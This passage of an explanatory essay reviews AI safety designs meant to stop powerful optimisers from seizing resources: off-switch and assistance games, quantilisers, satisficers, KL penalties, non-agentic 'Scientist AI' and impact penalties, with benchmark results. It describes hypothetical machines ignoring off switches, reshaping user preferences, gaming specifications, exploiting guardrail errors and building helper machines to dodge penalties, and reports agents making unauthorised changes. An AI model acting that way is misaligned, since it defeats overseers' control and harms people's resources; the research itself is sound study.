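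Even if the faulty robot learns that people need the river, it builds the dam, because both of its possible payoffs for the dam, 2 and 54, are more than it can get from the safe option or from shutting down. The error coincides with a real need for the river in 5% of cases, which means an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. No outcome is really worth more than 2, so the expected result is at best 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, whatever the human says and even if there is an off switch that the robot is free to ignore.

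If the programmers instead force the robot to obey a shutdown order, the human can ask for the safe option and switch off any robot that starts on the dam, which gives an expected value of 0.9. The losses return if the robot finds a way round the switch.

Carey also finds a gap in a safeguard that Milli and colleagues suggested. Their robot obeys people for a trial period while it checks how well its model predicts their choices, and defers to them permanently if it predicts badly. Carey imagines a robot that cannot tell a better action from a worse one. It sees people choose what looks like the same action every time, concludes that its predictions are perfect, and then takes the worse action indefinitely.

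The optimiser can also get human wants wrong without any bug. Someone who loses every game of chess may want to win and play badly, or may want to lose and play well, and the moves are the same in either case. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observing behaviour and preferring simpler explanations (Occam's razor) is not enough to work out what someone wants. Designers also have to assume something about how rational people are, and they cannot check that assumption by collecting more data.

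A sensible assumption about what people want seems easy to find for food, since people who plant, cook and eat presumably do not want to starve. It is harder to find one for supplies that run down slowly, because people overfish seas and pump groundwater faster than rain replaces it. An optimiser that assumed they were fully rational could conclude that they did not mind running out, and help them pump faster.

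A more careful machine might keep considering both explanations. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that a robot watching ambiguous actions would typically lose confidence and choose not to act. That would spare the groundwater, but a machine that stopped at every ambiguity would do very little, so its developers would be under pressure to limit the explanations it considers.

### Letting people say that they cannot choose

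Some of people's apparent irrationality comes from how developers ask about their preferences. To train language models, developers commonly show people two answers and make them pick the better one. Benavoli and colleagues point out that people often hold conflicting values, which make some options incomparable. Someone who wants both cheap power and a healthy river may have no settled preference about a dam. If forced to choose, they may say yes one day and no the next, even though neither value has changed.

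Such a person looks error-prone to the machine. If the machine also works with a single best guess about what the person wants, it never defers. Benavoli and colleagues would therefore let people answer that they cannot compare the options, and have the machine learn several utility functions for each person instead of one. They prove that deferring to a rational human is then never strictly worse than the alternatives. This guarantee is weaker than the one in the original game, where an uncertain machine always does best by deferring. Deferring now also counts as "not worse" when nobody can rank it against the alternatives, and in those cases Benavoli and colleagues have the machine take no action.

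They also tested how much it matters that a robot tracks its uncertainty. In 1,000 simulations, a robot received 30 error-prone comparisons from a human and then chose whether to act, do nothing or defer. Robots that represented their uncertainty did defer, while a robot with only a best guess never did. It made little difference whether the robots calculated their uncertainty almost exactly or used an approximation that needed less computation.

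The simulations partly answer another of Neth's objections. The case for waiting relies on a theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to revise its probabilities correctly. Exact revision is in general too hard to compute, and Neth argues that any chance of getting it wrong creates some situation in which the agent should refuse to learn. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case may also refuse. Good results in typical simulated decisions do not show that these refusals are harmless, particularly if one of them concerns the food supply.

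### Using resources before the answer is in

In the off-switch game, nothing happens while the robot waits. A real machine would need energy and computing power while it learned, and it could not return everything it used. The Bit Universe, where burning a bit destroys it permanently, shows how such a machine might choose. Burning the human region gives the machine 4, while sparing it gives 2 plus whatever the pattern 1010 is worth to people. Suppose the machine assigns a 90% chance to the pattern being worth nothing to them and a 10% chance to it being worth a great deal.

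| Possible value of the pattern | Burn now | Never burn | Ask first | Ask first, if delay costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 102 | 103.8 | 102.8 |

If the pattern might be worth 10, the machine asks when asking loses nothing, but a small loss from delay is enough to make it burn the region without asking. If the pattern might be worth 1,000, it asks in both cases. Such a learner is therefore most careful with whatever it thinks could matter enormously, which would protect food, water and air under any reasonable starting probabilities. It is less careful with things of moderate value and things whose importance it has not recognised. Human behaviour may be a poor guide to what it has missed. For example, hardly anyone buys air, so a record of purchases would contain little sign that people need it.

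The machine could also make its task easier by changing what people want. The assistance game excludes this by treating θ as fixed, but Neth warns that a real robot's proposals might change the user's preferences, and that the robot might have an incentive to make them easier to satisfy. People who came to be content with less land and energy would leave more for other uses, and the machine's measure would show no loss to them.

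### Whose preferences count

The basic assistance game has only one human. If that person were the machine's owner, everyone else would have only as much food as the owner wanted them to have. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) considers a robot that serves many people with conflicting preferences. Impossibility theorems from voting theory apply here, and people may gain by misleading the robot. Benavoli and colleagues show that a single human has no reason to lie to an assistant that shares all their interests.

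Suppose a machine decides whether to build a dam by adding up everyone's gains and losses. Each of 1,000 people in a city would gain 2, and each of ten farmers downstream would lose 100 because the dam would take the water they live on. The total is 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000, so the machine builds the dam. If the farmers act as though they would lose 300 each, the total becomes −1,000 and the machine doesn't build it. The city's residents have the same reason to exaggerate their gains.

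Fickinger and colleagues study a version in which people show their preferences by making real choices before the robot acts. To mislead the robot, people must choose something worse for themselves, and the researchers explore how far this deters them. But honesty would not protect these farmers, because the machine builds the dam precisely when everyone tells it the truth.

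## An optimiser with a limited goal or limited effort

A machine that serves human preferences has to learn what those preferences are and whose to count. Designers could avoid much of this work by giving the machine a small goal. If its goal is to make only a million paperclips, it seems to have no use for the world's farmland, and it should stop once it has made them.

### A million paperclips and no more

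In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers the goal of making exactly a million paperclips and concludes that it would not protect anyone. Suppose the machine scores 1 if it has succeeded and 0 otherwise, so that its expected score equals its confidence that it has succeeded. It counts the paperclips and is 99.9% sure. But its sensors might be faulty or its memories false, so it builds better instruments and counts again, which raises its confidence to 99.99% and its expected score by 0.0009. Another round of checks would add 0.00009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, and it gains nothing by stopping, so the machine keeps turning matter into instruments and computers.

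Bostrom calls this "infrastructure profusion". Asking for fewer paperclips would not help, because the machine would still use the resources to become more certain that it had met its goal. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, describes the same problem with a goal of only ten paperclips.

A goal that can be completed makes the machine more cautious while people can still fight back. If the machine is 99.9% sure of meeting its goal, seizing the Earth can raise that probability by at most 0.1 percentage points. If a failed attempt would lead people to destroy its paperclips, the attempt is worth making only if the chance of failure is below 0.1%. A machine built to make as many paperclips as possible might accept a 99% chance of failure, since success would multiply its score by far more than 100. But the machine with the limited goal loses its reason for caution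 once it has a decisive strategic advantage.

### Charges and deadlines

Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume in their theorems that extra resources are never a disadvantage. Designers could make that assumption false by penalising the machine for the resources it uses. Suppose each round of checks cuts the remaining chance of error to a tenth, and the designers subtract a millionth of a point per round. The sixth round adds 0.000009 to the expected score, more than the penalty. The seventh would add only 0.0000009, so the machine stops after six.

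However, if the penalty applied to the energy the machine used minus the energy it produced, the machine could lower it by covering farmland with solar panels, because the panels eventually produce more energy than they take to make. To protect the farmland, the penalty would have to include the land the machine used, which brings the design close to a general penalty for changing the world.

If the goal has a deadline, such as making the paperclips by midnight, nothing the machine does afterwards can change its score. A machine that is not certain its clock is right might still see a tiny chance that there is time left, so it would help to add a penalty too. Gallow's machine, told to deliver milk "as soon as possible", could spend forever afterwards checking that the milk had arrived. It would have much less reason to do so if it were told to deliver the milk "within the next ten minutes".

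According to *Superintelligence 12*, a short time horizon should make long-term investment in infrastructure less attractive than direct work on the task. That would discourage the machine from building solar farms that take years to become worthwhile, but not necessarily from using existing resources. By Freitas's figures, living matter holds about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, so a machine with only a day to finish would get more energy from burning crops than from collecting sunlight, if it could do either in time.

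Developers can also shorten a system's time horizon during training. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes "myopic" training, in which developers never adjust a system in response to outcomes beyond a set time, so it gets no reward for elaborate long-term plans. According to the paper, this should leave short-term performance intact, but a highly powerful agent could still exploit the people who rate its actions.

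### Good enough

Designers could also leave the goal alone and limit how hard the machine pursues it. One way is satisficing, Simon's rule of accepting any plan that meets a threshold. The LessWrong post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* gives the example of an agent that scores one point per paperclip and has a threshold of 9. Once the agent is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, its expected score is 0.9 × 10 = 9. That meets the threshold, so it doesn't count them again.

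This rule gives the agent no incentive to seize resources, but it doesn't forbid it. A plan that turns the Earth into paperclip factories also scores above 9, so it is just as acceptable as a plan to buy a box of wire. The agent's choice depends on the order in which it considers plans, or on how it selects among those that pass.

Choosing at random among the plans above its threshold would not make a satisficer safe. Turner and Tadepalli point out that a random choice favours whichever set contains more options. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a player who picks one of five opening moves at random avoids any given move 80% of the time. Similarly, if most of the plans above the threshold involve gathering resources, the satisficer will probably gather resources. Raising the threshold can make this more likely by ruling out the modest plans first.

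A satisficer could also build a more powerful agent to do the job, which is the plan that worried Benson-Tilsen and Soares. Or, as the post's title suggests, it could turn itself into a maximiser.

### Picking from the best of a trusted source

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the quantiliser, a design that restricts which plans the machine is likely to choose. It needs a trusted source of plans, such as a model of what a competent person would do, which gives each plan *a* a probability γ(*a*). The quantiliser ranks the plans by expected score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together have probability *q* under the source. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to γ. If *q* is 0.01, it chooses randomly from the top 1% of what the person might do. If *q* is 1, it imitates the person, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the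 plans the source could produce.

Discarding the other plans leaves a total probability of *q*, so the quantiliser divides by *q* to make the probabilities add up to 1 again. Its probability of choosing any plan, P(*a*), is therefore at most γ(*a*)/*q*. If *c*(*a*) is the harm a plan does, and is never negative, then

Σ P(*a*) × *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ γ(*a*) × *c*(*a*)

The quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the expected harm from the trusted source. Suppose the source has a 10⁻⁹ chance of proposing a plan that ruins the Earth's farmland. With *q* = 10⁻³, the quantiliser's chance of choosing that plan is at most 10⁻⁶, even if the plan has the highest score.

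The designers don't need to know which plan is ruinous, or even that farmland matters, because the inequality holds for every kind of harm, including those nobody thought of. This is a great advantage over a goal that has to list everything people need. MIRI adds that no other strategy that limits harm in this way gets a higher expected score.

But the guarantee protects people only from harms that are rare under the source, and some ways of ruining a food supply are ordinary human behaviour. If one in a hundred of the plans that farmers might follow drains the groundwater, and draining it gives the best harvest this year, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 could drain it every time. The bound on the probability of draining it is then 0.01/0.01 = 1, so it gives no protection.

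### The price in usefulness

The limit on bad plans applies equally to brilliant ones. If a person has a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding a cure for cancer, a quantiliser with *q* = 10⁻³ has at most a one-in-a-billion chance. Designers can approximate this quantiliser by drawing about 1,000 plans from a model of human behaviour and using the best, which gives roughly what the best of 1,000 people would do. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, another LessWrong post, observes that a system which draws only one plan is very unlikely to take over the world, and equally unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry.

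Developers who want better performance can reduce *q*. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, compares this to turning a knob that seems to improve performance while adding risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. In the farmland example, the bound reaches 1 when *q* is 10⁻⁹. According to Google DeepMind's document, satisficers and quantilisers probably won't be worth using, because they restrict a system's planning on every task, whether or not the task is dangerous.

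*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilisation on three simple games where a system can score well without doing what its designers want. In one, the designers want a simulated robot to hop forward but reward it for leaning forward, so a system that maximises the reward leans until it falls over. Quantilisers trained on recordings of human play did better than maximisers in all three games. With *q* = 0.01, the quantiliser was also much better at hopping than a system that simply imitated the recordings, but quantilisers were somewhat worse than imitators at the other two games.

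Carey also proves that quantilisers offer the best guarantee only if the stated goal can't underrate a plan by more than some fixed amount. Otherwise, a source can look safe on average because its large harms and large unrecorded benefits cancel out. Some of its farming plans might poison a river while others prevent a famine. A quantiliser selects by the stated goal, which counts neither effect, so it could choose mostly the plans that poison the river. If both the harms and the benefits can be unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

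### Many choices in a row

A superintelligence would make many decisions. If each carries a 10⁻⁶ chance of ruin, the chance of ruin over a million independent decisions is about 63%. With the trusted source's 10⁻⁹ chance per decision, it would be only about 0.1%.

The risk is much greater when the harm comes from a combination of choices. Suppose a machine decides each day whether to release water from a dam, and the fields downstream can survive a few dry days but not 30 in a row. A human operator who holds the water back on half of all days, at random, has about a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so for 30 days running. A quantiliser with *q* = 1/2 at most doubles the operator's chance of making each daily choice. But if holding water back scores better every day, the quantiliser does so every day, and the crops are certain to die, which makes this outcome 2³⁰ times as likely as it was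 with the human operator.

The machine could instead choose the whole month's schedule at once. With *q* = 1/2, its chance of picking the fatal schedule would then be at most two in a billion. However, it could pick only a better-than-average month, and if it had to choose a plan for its whole existence, it would make only one such selection. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

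A quantiliser might choose to build another machine, and *Embedded Agency* notes that it has no special reason to make its successors quantilisers too. MIRI's answer is that a quantiliser will avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if such plans are very rare in its source. That is less reassuring if the source is a model of people at an AI company, who might well consider building a powerful optimiser. If one in a thousand of their plans involved building one, a quantiliser with *q* = 10⁻³ could choose such a plan every time.

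### Just enough pressure

Marklund and colleagues' information bound applies when a machine pursues its goal at full strength. They also prove a more hopeful theorem, Goldilocks' Law, about pursuing a crude goal gently.

They start with the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about either the world or human preferences, and give them equal probabilities, P₀. The machine then chooses new probabilities, P, that make

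λ × (expected score) − D(P‖P₀)

as large as possible. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far P departs from P₀, and λ is the optimisation pressure. The solution multiplies each policy's starting probability by e^(λ × score) and rescales the results, as in Cross and colleagues' railway example.

Suppose some of the starting policies might be better for people than others in the real world. Marklund and colleagues show that, however few bits of information the designers can provide, there is then a goal containing no more than that, and a λ above zero, that leave people better off on average than the uninformed policies would. Slightly optimising for a roughly correct goal can therefore be better for people than not optimising at all.

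To see why the amount of pressure matters, suppose half of the policies are useless. They score 0 and leave people with the value they already have, 0.5. Nearly all the others help, scoring 1 and leaving people with 0.6. One in a million takes over the farmland, which scores 2 and leaves people with 0.

| λ | Average value to people | Chance of losing the farmland |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.0001% |
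| 5 | 0.599 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.575 | 4% |
| 15 | 0.08 | 87% |
| 20 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

At a pressure of 10, people are still better off on average than with no pressure, but they have a 4% chance of losing their food supply. Goldilocks' Law guarantees a benefit only on average. It also doesn't specify what λ to use or how large the benefit will be. Designers who increase the pressure until things go wrong may find the limit too late.

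Developers already use something similar. When they train a language model with rewards, they often penalise it for moving away from the pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text. Marklund and colleagues see this, like stopping the training early, as a way of constraining capabilities. But unlike an uninformed policy, a pretrained model has learned a great deal about the world and about how people pursue their aims, so a model that stays close to it may still be competent enough to do harm.

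The penalty also protects less well against rare disasters than a quantiliser does. Raising the chance of a ruinous plan from 10⁻⁹ to 1% adds only about a fifth of a bit to the divergence, because the other 99% of the behaviour hardly changes. A quantiliser with *q* = 10⁻³ can diverge from its source by as much as ten bits, yet it keeps that chance at or below 10⁻⁶. Carey argues more generally that methods which weigh reward against imitation can lead to unlimited losses.

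### A machine that only answers questions

A more radical proposal is to build a system with no goals in the world. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call their version "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories to explain observations, and the other would use these theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. They want it to help human scientists, check the actions of other AI systems, and assist research on safer superintelligence.

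A system that only answers questions could still seek resources. Minsky's machine had only a question to answer, and it took over the planet because more computers improved its chance of answering. The danger comes from choosing actions in the world by how much they improve the answers. Bengio and colleagues try to avoid this by fixing the training objective independently of the system's interactions with the world. The best solution to that objective is a set of probabilities that follow from the data. Seizing a power station would not change those probabilities, so the objective would not reward the system for doing it.

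Bengio and colleagues expect extra computing power to make the system both more accurate and safer, because it would come closer to that best solution. If they are right, its owners will have good reason to keep adding computers. The demand for energy and land would then come from people, who could at least decide to stop.

Answers can also change the world. If a trusted system predicts a grain shortage, people may hoard grain and cause one. A system rewarded when its predictions turn out to be accurate could learn to make self-fulfilling ones. Bengio and colleagues propose having the system predict what would happen if it didn't exist or had no influence. This removes the incentive, but the prediction may be wrong about the real world, where people have heard it.

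Asking the system for plans creates a larger difficulty. Suppose a company asks which plan would produce the most steel, and then carries it out. The system has no goal of its own, but together with the company it behaves like an optimiser that is indifferent to farmland. The company could also ask how likely the plan is to cause a famine, and might abandon the plan if it got an honest answer. But this protects people only if someone thinks to ask and the company cares about the answer.

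The same problem affects Scientist AI when it is used as a guardrail, estimating the probability of various harms from an agent's proposed action and blocking the action if the risk is too high. The guardrail can't block a harm that it doesn't assess. If it sometimes underestimates a risk, an agent that searches hard for actions that pass will tend to find those mistakes. Risks that are tolerable for a single action may also add up to an intolerable risk over a million actions.

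Bengio and colleagues' proposal is still a research plan, and they argue for it without equations. They recognise that a system meant to have no goals might still develop some, and they propose several precautions. *Superintelligence 12* leaves open whether the idea of a powerful system without goals makes sense.

### Competition from machines without limits

Even if a limited machine left people everything they needed, somebody else might build one without limits. Bengio and colleagues note that the leading companies already focus on agents, that competition makes developers less cautious, and that some people might release a dangerous superintelligence on purpose. A quantiliser that performs like the best of 1,000 people would be a poor defence against such a superintelligence.

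One reply is that some limits don't make a system much less useful. A short horizon may hardly affect a system that does short tasks, and a guardrail lets a company keep its agents while blocking their most dangerous actions. Bengio and colleagues also argue that scientists can turn a system's predictions into designs for experiments, so they could get much of the benefit of superintelligence without an agent. Relying on narrow systems might delay the danger and give researchers time to find something better. But a developer who doesn't want these limits can ignore them, so they work only if most developers accept them and can restrain the rest.

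A commenter on *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI* argues that competition could cause trouble even if nobody built an AI agent. People, companies and governments pursue a mixture of aims, and those that pursue easily measured ones, such as profit, tend to be more successful and so control a growing share of resources. Powerful tools that work best on measurable aims would widen their lead. People could then lose their farmland to richer competitors whose tools gave them better answers.

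## An optimiser penalised for changing the world

A quantiliser limits how hard a machine searches for a good plan. Designers could instead limit how much its plans change everything outside the task. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Armstrong and Levinstein point out that a powerful machine could filter spam by shutting down the internet, or cure a woman's cancer by destroying every cell in her body. Designers could forbid both, but the more powerful the machine became, the more solutions they would have to forbid. Armstrong and Levinstein propose instead giving the machine a general reason to leave the world roughly as it is, so that nobody has to list side effects in advance.

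Penalising an optimiser for changing the world could protect human survival because the present world already suits people. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, give two reasons: people have spent a long time improving the world, and they evolved in it. Humans need roughly the amount of oxygen that is now in the air, for example, though nobody chose that amount. A machine that kept the world close to its present state would keep the air breathable even if its designers never thought about air, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot would by holding omitted attributes fixed.

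An impact penalty changes the machine's goal to

total score = task score − λ × *d*(actual state, baseline state)

Designers have to choose a baseline state to compare the world with, a measure of deviation *d*, and a penalty strength λ. In the Bit Universe, an indifferent agent burned the whole human region, *h*, to raise its score from 2 to 4. Suppose the designers take the original pattern, 1010, as the baseline and subtract λ for every bit of *h* that ends up different. With any λ above 0.5, the agent leaves *h* alone. The people keep exactly the pattern they wanted, and the designers don't need to find out why people wanted it.

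### A world in which the machine stayed off

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which the machine never starts. The signal that switches it on passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. The machine can therefore estimate how the future would probably go with and without it running, and it loses points for the difference.

Comparing the two futures atom by atom would be useless, because every action eventually moves atoms everywhere. Armstrong and Levinstein would instead describe the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. Nobody has to measure these facts, because the machine only predicts them. Comparing probabilities also means that the machine is barely penalised for accidents it could not foresee,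 such as making breakfast for an unpredictable voter who then swings a close election.

In one version, the penalty is the largest difference that turning the machine on makes to the probability of any outcome. Suppose the only fact on the list is whether the wheat harvest is normal. The chance is 90% if the machine stays off and 20% if it carries out its plan, a difference of 0.7. If the strength λ is 10, the plan loses 7 points, which outweighs any gain from a task that can never be worth more than 1. For this reason, Armstrong and Levinstein want a limit on the task score and no limit on the penalty. But two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so this version never subtracts more than λ, however much the machine destroys.

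A machine with almost no effect is almost useless, so researchers have looked for ways to let chosen effects through. In one example, two machines each work out one of the two coordinates needed to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each assumes that the other is off, in which case the laser would miss and its own answer would have little effect. Since both are on, the laser has both coordinates and deflects the asteroid.

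### Counting what the machine can no longer reach

The simplest measure of irreversible change is whether the agent can still return the world to the baseline. By that measure, breaking one vase is as bad as breaking a hundred. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore count how many states the agent has put out of reach:

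*d* = (1/*N*) × Σ max(reach(*b*, *s*) − reach(*c*, *s*), 0)

Here *b* is the baseline state, *c* is the current state, and the sum runs over all *N* possible states *s*. Reach is 0 if the agent cannot get to *s*, and otherwise it is higher when the agent needs fewer steps to get there. In the simplest version, reach is 1 for any state the agent can get to eventually.

Suppose there are three fields, and the agent can permanently ruin any of them. At the start it can reach all eight combinations of healthy and ruined fields. Ruining one field leaves four within reach, so the penalty is 0.5. Ruining a second raises the penalty to 0.75, and a third to 0.875. Each field adds half as much as the one before, and with twenty fields the last would add about a millionth. If ruining the first field was worth the penalty, ruining the others is too, provided the agent gains as much from each.

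Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, with weights learned from human feedback. That would help the fields, but it brings back the problem of learning what people value. Their measure also counts only losses. A machine that took over the power grid could reach more states than before, so it would be penalised only for whatever it made unreachable along the way.

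### Counting new abilities too

Alexander Turner, who also led the work on power-seeking theorems, proposed a penalty that counts gains. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, call it attainable utility preservation. The designers add a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the agent's reward becomes

R′(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)

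R is the reward for the task and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The agent never pursues these goals, but it is penalised for changing its ability to achieve them.

Suppose that after doing nothing, the agent could score 10 on each of three auxiliary goals. Buying a box of wire raises one of these scores to 11, so the penalty is λ/30. Seizing the power grid raises the three scores to 30, 25 and 35, so the penalty is 2λ.

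Of the three penalties, this one addresses the seizure of resources most directly. Taking resources should alter an agent's prospects for almost any goal, so the designers don't need to know which goals matter. Turner and colleagues had another reason to penalise gains in ability as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown, because avoiding it preserves abilities the agent would otherwise lose.

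But the formula protects people less as the agent becomes stronger. Qᵢ is calculated on the assumption that the agent will go on to do whatever serves the auxiliary goal, which may include seizing resources one step later. Turner and colleagues ran into this problem with an off switch that the agent could disable at either of two steps. Disabling it at the first step changed the agent's prospects by only 1, because the agent could still have disabled it at the second. Compared with actually being off, the change would have been 250 at their usual discount rate. They address this by comparing futures in which the agent does nothing for several more steps, by which time it can no longer disable the switch.

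Farmland, however, is still there several steps later. If a machine could take the land on any day, its options already include whatever it could do with the land, so taking it changes those options by little more than a day's delay.

### Tests in small worlds

Researchers first tested these penalties on gridworlds, simulated floors of a few dozen squares. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal square. When the baseline was the world's starting state, agents with either of the two newer penalties took the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would be an irreversible change. A machine penalised for departures from the starting state therefore has a reason to stop people eating. The problem disappeared when the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

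Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty strengths, from 0.1 to 300, and kept whichever did best on a hidden score that counted side effects. Designers of a superintelligence would have no such score for the whole world.

Turner and colleagues ran five tests with 30 random auxiliary goals. The agent got 1 point for completing its task and lost 2 for causing the side effect, a penalty it could not observe.

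| Desired behaviour | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal without wedging a crate in a corner | fails | passes | passes |
| Reach the goal without bumping into a person | fails | passes | passes |
| Leave the off switch alone | fails | fails | passes |
| Rescue a vase without putting it back in danger | passes | fails | passes |
| Let a pallet reach a person | passes | passes | passes |

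The agent that passed all five tests had a perfect model of the grid and planned nine steps ahead. A version without the model failed the off-switch test. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass every test too if it used their baseline and counted gains. In the crate test, five random goals were enough, which supports their idea that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals increase and decrease together.

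SafeLife, a larger test, is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive, and small disturbances can spread a long way. According to *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), both penalties needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, using a single auxiliary goal generated automatically from random exploration. The agents earned reward for building or removing certain patterns, but not for sparing the green cells. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

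| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | higher |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about the same |
| Build among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

These are good results for a penalty that contained no information about green cells. But if the green cells were farms, more than a quarter of the damage would remain even in the best result. A cruder penalty, for every cell that differed from its starting state, protected green cells better in two of the tasks, but the agent earned less reward. Where new cells kept appearing, the agent with that penalty wandered and usually earned nothing.

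These experiments are old, but *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) describes impact measures as still limited to relatively simple environments, because they depend on observing the environment's state.

Researchers have mostly measured the side effects of language-model agents during evaluation, as *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes. *Agent-Diff* (2026) fails an agent on a task if it makes any change the task did not call for. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests whether agents know when merely reading something would remove an option they need later.

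*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. When three models had to get confirmation before making changes, violations fell by 52–71%, but task completion rates also fell by 13–17 percentage points.

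None of these benchmarks tests an impact penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) comes closest. It keeps the form of Turner's penalty but replaces the agent's own abilities with overseers' scores. Overman and Bayati consider the method less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

### A helper that pays nothing

A penalty on the agent's own abilities has a loophole. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews an argument that the agent can build a second machine and let that machine gain the power, because the penalty covers only what the first agent can do. The helper must be outside the agent's control by the time it starts to act, or its abilities would count as the agent's own. Building it must also change the agent's prospects very little. If the helper then seizes the world's farmland for the original task and leaves the agent as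 able as before, the agent incurs no penalty.

According to Naiff and Goel, the loophole gets around penalties on gains in ability but not penalties on losses. This is a problem for Turner's penalty, which is relevant to the seizure of resources because it counts gains. Armstrong and Levinstein's version is safer here because it compares whole worlds, so ruined farmland counts regardless of which machine ruined it.

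### When the baseline is bad for people

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, the world in which the machine stayed off, creates a different danger. Suppose the machine earns a reward for delivering grain to people who would otherwise starve. Once it has the reward, it is still penalised for the survivors, because their survival is a change from the baseline, so it may gain by taking the grain away again. Krakovna and colleagues saw a harmless version of this in a gridworld, where agents rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward and put the vase back to be smashed.

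Turner's baseline avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the machine gains nothing by reversing its earlier work. But sometimes it should reverse that work. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses a robot that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in wind that will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door. The robot is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't remove the penalty. Lindner and colleagues conclude that designers still need a baseline that permits only the right kind of undoing.

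Doing nothing can also be disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. Doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent driving it isn't penalised for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled anyway. The same flaw could leave people without food. If a machine runs a country's irrigation, the crops die if it does nothing, so letting them die matches the baseline. If farmers are already draining an aquifer, a machine that uses the last of the water when they would have leaves the aquifer no emptier than the baseline. And if a rival company's machine would otherwise strip the planet, the baseline includes that damage, so a machine that strips the planet first isn't penalised for the end result.

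### Small effects, large goals

A penalty on each machine does not limit the combined effect of many. A thousand machines that each lower the water table by a millimetre together lower it by a metre. Armstrong and Levinstein recognise the problem and suggest making each machine indifferent to whether the others exist, though they call this a patch. The patch is also hard to reconcile with their asteroid example, which works because two machines that have little effect separately have a large effect together.

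Setting the penalty's strength is no easier. Suppose seizing the power grid would let the machine make a million more paperclips, worth a point each. The penalty for seizing it was 2λ, so λ has to exceed 500,000 to prevent it. At that strength, buying a box of wire loses the machine more than 16,000 points, so it never makes anything. In the gridworlds, Turner and colleagues' agent never reached its goal once λ was above 1, and in SafeLife it stopped moving at high strengths.

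Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a very large λ and lowering it until the machine does something useful. They warn that the machine could go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. This happens in the Bit Universe if the penalty covers every bit instead of only those in *h*, as it would if the designers didn't know which changes mattered. To make each 1 in *g*, the agent has to change one bit to a 1 and burn another for energy, so making *n* of them scores *n* × (1 − 2λ). When λ is 0.51, the agent does nothing. When λ is 0.49, it makes all four and burns the whole human region. No value of λ reliably makes it stop at the two it could get from *g* alone.

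Capping the task score at 2 would make the agent stop there. However, it would be indifferent between burning two bits of *g* and two of *h*, because the penalty is the same.

### Whose options the penalty protects

Turner's penalty preserves the machine's options, so it protects people only where their options depend on the same things. The overlap is large in a factory, where broken equipment sets back both people and the machine, and it is probably large for land and energy too. It is much smaller for food and oxygen, because a machine that needs neither could poison the soil with little effect on its ability to achieve most random goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's effects on distant parts of the world may not affect its auxiliary scores.

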